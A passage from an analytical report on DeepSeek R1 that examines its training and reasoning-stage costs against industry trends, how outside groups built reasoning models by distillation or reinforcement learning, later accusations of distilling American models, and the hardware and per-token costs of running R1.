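| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Reasoning total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| **Both** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

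The reasoning stage therefore accounted for 5% of the total cost of the final runs, and R1-Zero made up more than two-thirds of the reasoning stage's cost. Headlines that put R1's cost at $6 million were roughly right about that total, but a headline figure of $294,000 left out the base model.

Epoch AI found the V3 figure plausible and, if anything, high for a model of that design, though some readers suspected that DeepSeek had understated it. Epoch estimated that the chips did useful arithmetic at only about 23% of their theoretical rate, because V3's design makes them exchange a great deal of data. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to V3's size and training data and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text, which outsiders can't verify, though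 they can confirm the model's size from the published weights.

Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the reasoning stage, Epoch AI had estimated it at about $1 million. That estimate assumed the settings from DeepSeek's earlier work, which implied more than 500 million sampled answers. The settings in the later paper imply 5.3 million for R1-Zero, about a hundredth as many, yet R1-Zero cost a fifth of the estimate. Each answer evidently used far more chip time than Epoch AI had assumed, which partly offset its overestimate of the number of answers. The disclosed cost works out at about 4 cents per answer, including the updates to the model.

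In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) claimed that DeepSeek had left the number out on purpose because it would reveal more chips than the company's account suggested. The figure DeepSeek later published does not support this. R1 and R1-Zero each used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3.

### What the accounts leave out

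The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a cost of $5.576 million for V3 and states in the same paragraph that this figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". The R1 cost table similarly has no line for DeepSeek's first trials of its method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, the annotators who rewrote and checked the cold-start data, or the unsuccessful attempts discussed elsewhere in the supplement.

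The reported costs also leave out staff salaries, data collection and buildings. They count hardware only at an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, whose chips had to be bought. Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million to one line in a product's bill of materials. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate, and said that one of V3's important techniques had taken a team several months to develop. But DeepSeek also used those servers to serve customers and train other models, and its parent fund used them for trading, so the total is not the cost of R1, and neither is the $294,000.

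The two accounts are also hard to separate. R1 started from V3's base model and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data, while V3's post-training used reasoning from an earlier model in the R1 series. Neither table lists that earlier model separately.

Reports from other developers give a better idea of how much such omissions matter. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on reasoning models for Cantonese, puts the main reinforcement-learning stage at 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with failed attempts, an increase of 46%. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models with fully open training data, criticizes the practice of quoting a single dollar figure for training cost. Its developers ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings. For fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of almost 37,000 GPU-hours. Relative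 to the cost of its final run, DeepSeek could have spent much more on experiments than these developers did, since it was developing new methods as well as tuning known ones.

### Whether the cost broke with the trend

The idea of a break came from comparisons with other companies' costs. Mercer and colleagues repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) made a firmer comparison, with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. V3 performed as well or better with 2.788 million GPU-hours of training, compared with Llama's 30.84 million on better chips. The paper inferred that algorithms could keep improving models even if computing power stopped growing.

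Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied to the first kind of claim within days of the sell-off. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* estimated that the cost of a given ability normally falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier, so a model of equal quality should by then have cost three or four times less. Amodei allowed another factor of two because V3 was somewhat weaker. A training cost eight times lower than Sonnet's would therefore have been normal. If Sonnet had cost $30 million (an invented figure within that range), V3's training cost was a little over five times lower.

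Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, as the head of a competing company and an advocate of tighter chip controls, and outsiders cannot check the Sonnet figure. Others reached similar views. Heim and Huang wrote in a guest article for ChinaTalk that V3's low compute was unsurprising because machine-learning algorithms had always become more efficient over time. Heim was applying a theory from his own work, since he had co-written the paper on the access effect. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used the same fourfold rate, although they credited DeepSeek with being first to reach that combination of cost and ability. SemiAnalysis thus agreed with Amodei about the trend, and its dispute with DeepSeek's admirers was about total spending.

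V3 cost about one-eleventh as much to train as Llama 3.1, which came out only five months earlier. At a fourfold annual decline, costs should have fallen by less than half in that time. Most of the gap arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas V3 uses 37 billion, about one-eleventh as many. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on each token. The idea was several years old, and Meta had chosen not to use it. DeepSeek's achievement was to make it work so well at that scale and to train the model efficiently enough to keep the savings.

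As another rough comparison, GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million and came out 21 months before V3. If costs fell fourfold each year, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $9 million by the time V3 came out, and DeepSeek spent $5.6 million on a better model. V3 was probably on the trend or modestly ahead of it. For V3 to have cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, those models would have had to cost about $280 million, far more than Amodei's range for Sonnet.

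### What the bill says about the access effect

Pilz and colleagues predicted that falling costs would let more developers afford to build models with a given ability. V3 fits this prediction well. A company that was not among the biggest spenders trained a base model close in ability to the American models of the previous year, and many technology firms could have afforded the final training run.

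The access effect is the fall in a model's cost as methods and chips improve. The $294,000 cost of R1's reasoning stage is weaker evidence of this effect than it seems. OpenAI has not published what it spent on o1's reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell whether R1's figure was a reduction. Amodei thought that every company was still spending little on this stage, because the method was new and raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. If he was right, R1's reasoning stage was cheap because this kind of training was cheap for everyone at first, not because methods and chips had improved.

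Heim and Huang argued that researchers may need many chips to discover how to use fewer, because they work by trial and error. DeepSeek had those chips. A newcomer with exactly $5.87 million in January 2025 could not have made R1, because it would not have known which training run to pay for. DeepSeek lowered the cost for later developers by publishing its method and the V3 weights. They could skip both the search for a method and training a base model, so the relevant cost became that of the reasoning stage.

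Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as budgets for the second stage grew to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Later models provide a partial test of his prediction.

### Later bills for reinforcement learning

Few developers report this stage separately. The table includes larger models and two smaller projects. Costs marked with an asterisk are the reported hours multiplied by DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour.

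| Model | Year | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Cost | Main cost left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, including R1-Zero and data | 2025 | 147,000 | $294,000 | Base model, trial runs |
| *MiniMax-M1* | 2025 | About 258,000 | $534,700 | Base model, further pre-training |
| *Olmo 3*, extended 32B run | 2025 | About 113,000 | $226,000* | Base model, earlier post-training |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 2026 | 1,697 | $3,400* | Base model, failed attempts |
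| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 2026 | 763 | $1,500* | Other stages, discarded runs |

Five months after the original R1, the Chinese company MiniMax reported comparable or better results in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Its reinforcement learning cost $534,700, almost twice as much as R1's. That figure excludes the 7.5 trillion tokens of additional pre-training that MiniMax first gave its base model. Scaling V3's cost by tokens and active parameters suggests that this pre-training would have cost over $3 million. DeepSeek's published reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, failed to produce long reasoning on MiniMax's unusual design, so the company had to devise a replacement.

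DeepSeek also raised its own spending on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of pre-training cost, up from about 5.5% for R1. DeepSeek listed too little computation after pre-training as one reason open models did poorly on hard tasks. By then it had also simplified GRPO, which still subtracted the group's average reward but no longer divided by the standard deviation.

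OpenAI has disclosed the total training compute for the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss reasoning models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the total as 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, somewhat less than V3 took on a similar chip. This figure does not separate reinforcement learning from the rest of training.

Reinforcement learning takes far less compute in small projects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which covers a model for Indian languages, records 763 GPU-hours for the released reinforcement-learning run out of about 53,000 in total, or 1.4%. The share was over 80% for the Cantonese models because their developers did little other training. A percentage like R1's 5% therefore depends heavily on how much of the earlier training the developer had to do. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collects estimates for several small open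 models, including about 1,536 H100 GPU-hours for a 4-billion-parameter model and 96 hours on a cheaper chip for another. By November 2026, *PocketRL* (2026) had described reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card.

The cost of basic reasoning training kept falling, as the access effect implies, while developers who wanted the best open models spent more than DeepSeek had spent on R1. Amodei's warning was wrong if it meant that only a few companies could still make a reasoning model as good as R1. It may have been right about the newest models, but none of these accounts covers what the leading closed developers spend on reinforcement learning.

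## How R1's outputs and method let others build reasoning models

Other developers could build on DeepSeek's work by training a model on answers that R1 had written, or by repeating R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on a base model of their own. DeepSeek tried both on smaller models and found that training on R1's answers took less computing power and worked better. Outside groups also tried both methods, some for less than the price of a textbook. American companies accused DeepSeek of having copied their models.

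### Six models trained on R1's examples

DeepSeek built the six smaller models it released with R1 from ordinary open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. It fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 examples it had used to fine-tune R1, most of them written by an intermediate version of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, mathematics and code account for three-quarters of the examples and, because those answers are long, over 90% of the tokens. Only about 10,000 examples deal with science.

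Fine-tuning teaches the student model to predict the teacher's text. If the teacher's chain of thought and answer consist of tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, more than 5,000 times in an average example. In reinforcement learning it would have to write the whole answer itself and would get one score at the end. That goes a long way towards explaining why copying is cheaper. DeepSeek made two or three passes through the examples. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for a student with 32 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of the compute for V3's pre-training.

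DeepSeek did not train the students with reinforcement learning, although it expected this would improve them substantially. The table compares the students with R1, GPT-4o and o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent programming problems. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
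|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1,820 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
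| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's examples beats o1-mini on every benchmark except Codeforces. Alibaba's own chat version of the same model scores 26.7% on the AIME and 49.0% on graduate-level science, so R1's examples added about 46 points in contest mathematics but only 13 in science.

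The smallest student is even more lopsided. It solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but only half as many programming problems. It scores 33.8% on the four-option multiple-choice science test, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has the best science score of the six, even though the 32-billion-parameter Qwen is better at the AIME. A larger base model probably learned more science in pre-training, and a student can't get much of that knowledge from 10,000 examples.

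DeepSeek published no scores for the student models on obscure facts, general writing or following instructions, so its evidence that R1's abilities carry over to them is limited to mathematics, science and code.

### Copying compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model directly with reinforcement learning, using settings close to R1-Zero's. The run lasted over 10,000 steps, during which the model generated more than five million answers.

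| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The directly trained model performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, but much worse than the distilled one. For a developer with a model of this size, training on R1's outputs was therefore more useful than repeating its training method.

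The distilled models depended on R1, though, and none of them matched it on any of the five tests. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also depends more on the starting model. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Pure reinforcement learning began to improve performance at 32 billion parameters.

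Size was not the only factor, because DeepSeek did succeed with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-following version. Alibaba had released the model in August 2024, before o1, so its training text could not have included chains of thought from o1 or its successors. This makes it a cleaner test than V3, whose pre-training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

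### Clark's argument about control

On 27 January 2025, the day of the stock-market sell-off, Jack Clark wrote in issue 397 of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, that the distilled models were the most underhyped part of the release. According to the issue's headline, AI proliferation was now "guaranteed". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's American competitors.

Clark's argument starts from the finding that fewer than a million examples can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. A government that wants to control such models can't rely only on restricting chips and electricity, because fine-tuning needs so little of either. It also has to keep the examples from getting out, which means monitoring the services that run reasoning models. OpenAI had made copying harder by hiding o1's chains of thought. But anyone can download R1 and have it write as many chains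 of thought as they like, and no company can cut them off. DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement-learning method, so developers could produce examples without R1. Clark concluded that "all these forms of control have become moot".

The newsletter claims in one place that "pretty much any LLM" can be converted into a reasoning model, and in another that any "sufficiently powerful base model" can. DeepSeek's results support only the second claim. After training on the same 800,000 examples, the smallest Qwen model scored 28.9% on AIME and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6%.

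Training a strong base model is still expensive. V3 cost more than $5 million to train, so hardware controls could still affect who trains the next generation of base models. They made little difference in January 2025 to someone who wanted a model like DeepSeek's distilled ones, because Alibaba and Meta were giving suitable base models away. Whether the controls matter to outsiders in the future depends on whether the companies that train base models keep publishing the weights.

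Clark was right that hiding o1's reasoning no longer protected much, but that protection had begun to weaken before R1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking already returned its reasoning along with its answers, and anyone could download QwQ-32B-Preview. R1 was a better model to distil from, nobody could withdraw it, and its licence expressly allowed distillation. The models distilled from R1 scored below it, so its release helped others build reasoning models up to roughly its own level. How to protect stronger closed models remained an open problem.

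### What outside groups built by copying

Ten days before R1 came out, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, finished Sky-T1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview. The team put the training cost at under $450. Bespoke Labs, a data company, then trained a model on the same number of examples from R1. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model of the same name, trained on examples from Gemini, and compares it with both. All the models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

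| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | Gemini | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

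Bespoke-32B scored 20 points higher than Sky-T1 on the AIME after training on the same number of examples. The two projects also used different questions and training settings, but a gap that large suggests that R1's outputs were better training data for mathematics. On the science test, the two models differed by about one point. All the fine-tuned models scored between 56% and 63% on it, whether they were trained on 1,000 examples or 800,000, which again suggests that the base model's knowledge limits scores in science.

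"s1: Simple test-time scaling" tested how little data is needed to train a reasoning model. The researchers collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including past AIME exams and Stanford's doctoral exams in probability, and had Gemini write a chain of thought and a solution for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they selected 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of thought.

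Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about 7 GPU-hours, or $14 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek used in its own accounts. The $14 excludes Gemini's fees, the search for a good selection and, above all, Alibaba's pre-training.

The selection mattered a great deal. Trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, the model scored only 36.7% on the AIME. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave a score of 53.3%, which was not clearly better than the score with the selected 1,000. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the selected set were correct. Those errors should have badly hurt the performance of a model that learned mathematical facts from its examples, so it seems more likely that s1 learned a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again.

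Muennighoff and colleagues also found a simple way to control how long s1 reasons, called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker that ends the chain of thought, so the model answers from the reasoning it has produced so far. To lengthen it, the program blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. In one example, s1 first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three.

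Blocking the marker raised s1's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two questions out of 30. The gain levelled off after the marker had been blocked about six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into loops. Budget forcing shows that a user can adjust an open model's thinking time from outside, but it is weak evidence that doing so makes the model much better.

The team later built a similar small dataset with R1's chains of thought in place of Gemini's. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of such methods, the resulting s1.1 family includes Qwen models of several sizes. Muennighoff and colleagues call s1.1 better than s1. The original s1, however, used nothing from R1, so the team could have built it even if DeepSeek had never released R1.

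### What outside groups built by reinforcement learning

TinyZero, another Berkeley project, repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in January 2025 for under $30. Its 3-billion-parameter model learned to play Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and began to test and correct its own attempts. A program can check every answer instantly, and the game needs almost no outside knowledge. TinyZero confirmed that the method works outside DeepSeek, but the model it produced is far from a general reasoning model.

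Researchers soon extended the approach to ordinary mathematics. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites three follow-up studies in which simple reinforcement learning helped smaller models reason for longer and score better. Small size therefore does not always prevent the method from working, despite DeepSeek's own failures with small models. However, the example of Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the outcome depends on how much mathematics the base model has already learned.

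Open-R1, a project that the model-hosting company Hugging Face started days after R1's release, aimed to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had withheld. It planned to train models on R1's outputs first and repeat the reinforcement learning afterwards. Its best-known early product was a dataset of 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions by R1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset performed nearly as well as DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. This part of the project reproduced the distilled models but still relied on R1 to generate the reasoning.

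Among later projects, Olmo 3 is one of the most complete open counterparts to R1, since its developers published the pre-training data along with the weights and code. They fine-tuned it on reasoning generated by other models and then applied reinforcement learning. The extended reinforcement-learning run for the 32-billion-parameter version took about three-quarters as many GPU-hours as R1's whole reasoning stage. Anyone can make a small reasoning model for a few dollars, but building a strong one from scratch still requires a large cluster.

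### Nesov's prediction against this record

Nesov had warned that cheap training might later unlock hidden abilities in published models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a good test because Meta released it in July 2024, two months before o1. After training on DeepSeek's examples, it scored 50.4% on the AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. When Meta decided to publish the weights, nobody outside the leading laboratories could have tested the model with this kind of training. Nesov's warning proved correct for mathematics within five months.

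In science the same model reached only 49.0%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a way of reasoning without adding the knowledge that o1-preview had.

*OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* was less accurate about how reasoning models would spread. Nesov thought that chatbots might take over the labelling, but R1-Zero needed hardly any, and later developers could copy R1. Nesov had considered copying and leaks, but not that a company would give its chains of thought away.

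In the comments under the post, Nesov also suggested that larger base models might need only a little adaptation to draw out their reasoning. s1 came close to this with a fairly small model. Its makers suppose that Qwen's pre-training text already contained a great deal of reasoning and that their 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), from the same project, goes further, treating s1 as evidence that reasoning is latent in pre-trained weights.

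The incorrect solutions in s1's data support that view, but it can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's student model, trained on a much larger dataset from a better teacher, scored 16 points higher than s1 on the AIME, even when s1 used budget forcing. Either the extra examples taught the model something new, or 1,000 examples were too few to bring out all the ability it already had.

Nesov's main worry was about dangerous reasoning in a model trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek's largest distilled model probably took about an eightieth of that to train, assuming that Meta trained its base model on 15 trillion tokens, as it did the larger model in the same family. None of these projects tested whether a model could help someone do harm. The replications confirm that the hidden ability exists and is cheap to unlock, but they don't test the danger Nesov had in mind.

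### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. It did not publish the evidence. If DeepSeek had depended on OpenAI's outputs, R1 would be weaker evidence of what a company could do independently, and its training costs would leave out an important input.

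DeepSeek could not have trained on o1's raw chains of thought, as others later did with R1's, because OpenAI did not show them to users. It could still have trained on o1's final answers or on text from GPT-4o. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add such text, but this doesn't establish where all of V3's fine-tuning examples came from.

Copying other models' outputs might have improved DeepSeek's writing or general answers, but it isn't needed to explain the reasoning. The best evidence for this is R1-Zero, which had no worked examples to imitate. Other groups saw the same kind of improvement when they applied R1-Zero's training method to other models.

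In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation, naming DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies. The agencies allege that DeepSeek had been extracting data from American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3, and call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the cost of obtaining that data.

The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied does not fit the original R1 well, because it includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of R1 and V3, which kept their names through several updates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the first R1. But the abilities listed as targets are mostly ones such as legal work, creative writing and coaching, and they don't include mathematics or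 competitive programming, where R1 did best. The agencies may have evidence that they have not released. The published evidence makes it plausible that DeepSeek distilled American models at some point, but does little to show that R1's reasoning came from them.

### Distillation after R1

The companies gave more detail in 2026, mostly about later models. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a summary of the post, attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

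DeepSeek's share was therefore under 1%, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. The summary describes DeepSeek's requests as aimed at reasoning and chains of thought, and s1 had shown how much a model could gain from 1,000 well-chosen examples. But an exchange might contain only a short answer of little use for training.

At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). By late October, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. The joint advisory had called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but counts of exchanges can't establish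 that, because they don't show how much worse the models would have been without the data. The accusers also have a commercial interest, since they compete with the companies they accuse.

The accusations nevertheless bear on Clark's argument. All of these companies could use R1 to generate chains of thought without restriction. If they still opened thousands of false accounts to query Claude, they must have expected its outputs to improve their models in ways that R1's could not. Access to the outputs of the best closed models was still worth protecting in 2026, so R1 had not made this form of control moot for newer abilities.

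Those outputs are difficult to protect, however. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. The agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct campaigns fairly simple to stop but sees no easy answer to developers who buy other customers' conversations with a model. In that case, the closed model's owner sees only normal use by a paying customer.

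## Running R1: how users add their own inference compute

R1's weights are free to download, but the hardware to run them costs money. A user can get one answer for a few cents, or spend thousands of times as much on a single problem by paying for more attempts and more checking. Kidd had argued that running costs would stop most people from getting much out of an advanced model, even if they had the weights. With R1, outsiders could work out the hardware costs and measure how much the extra spending improved the results.

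### The machine for the full model

R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic but not memory. Each layer contains 256 small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to eight of them, according to Pounds, in *DeepSeek-R1 Now Live With NVIDIA NIM*. The next token may go to a different eight, so the machine has to keep all the experts in fast memory. The weights take up

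memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

At eight bits per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 GB of memory. Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that DeepSeekMath-V2, a later DeepSeek model of about the same size, takes up 689 GB. The best gaming graphics cards of early 2025 had 32 GB. Eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips have 640 GB in total, which is slightly too little, but eight of the newer H200s have 1,128 GB, enough for the weights and the conversations in progress.

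Pounds reports that a server with eight H200s can produce up to 3,872 tokens per second. This is the total across many simultaneous users, and the server reaches it only when busy. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, a server running at full capacity would produce 13.9 million tokens an hour for $24, or $1.72 per million. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million, so by this estimate it could have covered the cost of the chips without a subsidy. Someone renting the same server for private use would pay $24 an hour however few tokens they needed.

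Running R1 soon became much cheaper. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a top speed of over 30,000 tokens per second on eight of its new Blackwell chips. It also reported that the cost per token had fallen by a factor of about 32 since January, thanks to better software and hardware. The Blackwell chips ran the model at four bits per parameter and the older chips at eight, so some of the gain came from compressing the model.

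### Smaller machines and rented access

Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter less precisely. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, the blogger thezvi quotes the developer Awni Hannun, who ran the full model on two Apple desktop computers with M2 Ultra chips. Hannun's version used about four bits per parameter, which reduces the weights to roughly 336 GB. It generated text faster than a person reads. Rounding the parameters can make a model less accurate, and Hannun gave no test scores.

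A home setup like this is slow for hard problems. At an assumed 10 tokens per second, a 20,000-token answer takes 33 minutes, and 64 such answers generated one after another take a day and a half.

The distilled models need much less memory. Hannun told a laptop owner with 128 GB of memory that the 32-billion-parameter version would run at eight bits per weight "no problem", since its weights take up about 32 GB. The owner would get most of R1's ability in contest mathematics but less of its scientific knowledge.

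Most people have no reason to own the hardware. DeepSeek launched R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, with a discount for repeated input. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Other companies could host the same weights, so customers who didn't trust DeepSeek with their data could use another host. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for hosted models, shows R1 at $0.70 and $2.50, close to DeepSeek's launch prices.

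thezvi thought that R1 might be only about ten times cheaper than o1 for someone who needs just the final answer, because R1's users also pay for the chain of thought. But OpenAI billed o1's hidden reasoning as output too, so the adjustment seems unnecessary. In a test on planning puzzles that thezvi cites, R1 cost a twenty-first as much as o1-preview for similar results.

The price per token can still be misleading when only one of the models reasons at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length, cost $15 per million output tokens, almost seven times R1's price. But it did the same puzzles for about a fifth of what R1 cost, presumably because it wrote far less, though it also did worse on them.

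### Longer chains of thought

R1 reasons at greater length on harder problems. DeepSeek tested it on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model solved 61.8% of them, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote 711 tokens per problem. For a question like 1 + 1, R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens.

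At DeepSeek's launch price, the average chain of thought cost 2 cents and the longest cost about 4 cents. R1 needed about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, far short of the thousandfold increase in inference compute that Kidd had in mind.

These figures do not show that R1 would solve more problems if users made it think for longer. R1 writes long answers to hard problems and still gets many of those problems wrong. DeepSeek also found that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions or gets stuck in a faulty line of reasoning. Users can force an open model to keep thinking, but with s1 the gains soon levelled off.

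### Many attempts and a vote

A user can instead run the model several times and take the most common final answer. With 16 attempts per problem, this raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. The same method raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%. The two 2024 papers contain 30 problems in total, so R1 gained about two more correct answers.

The smaller models gained more. The table shows the percentage scores *DeepSeek-R1* reports for them and for two chat models on the same exam.

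| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 |

With 64 votes, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model does better than a single attempt by R1. If the answers are equally long, this takes about 12 times as much arithmetic as one answer from R1, but the small model's weights fit in 7 GB of memory. Someone with an ordinary laptop and plenty of time can therefore match the full model on this kind of problem.

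GPT-4o gained only four points from 64 attempts. On the larger set of contest problems, voting over 16 attempts barely helped it, although the attempts together used more tokens than R1's single answer. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another, and that GPT-4o rarely goes back to correct itself within an attempt. Reasoning training therefore gave users more than they could get by running an ordinary model many times.

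Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will almost always win with enough votes. But if the model makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, more votes make that mistake more likely to win.

### Attempts that a program can check

A reliable checker removes this problem, because a single right answer is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

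1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A model that is right 1% of the time has a 47% chance of producing at least one right answer in 64 attempts. Voting would almost never pick that answer, but a checker that can recognize right answers would find it.

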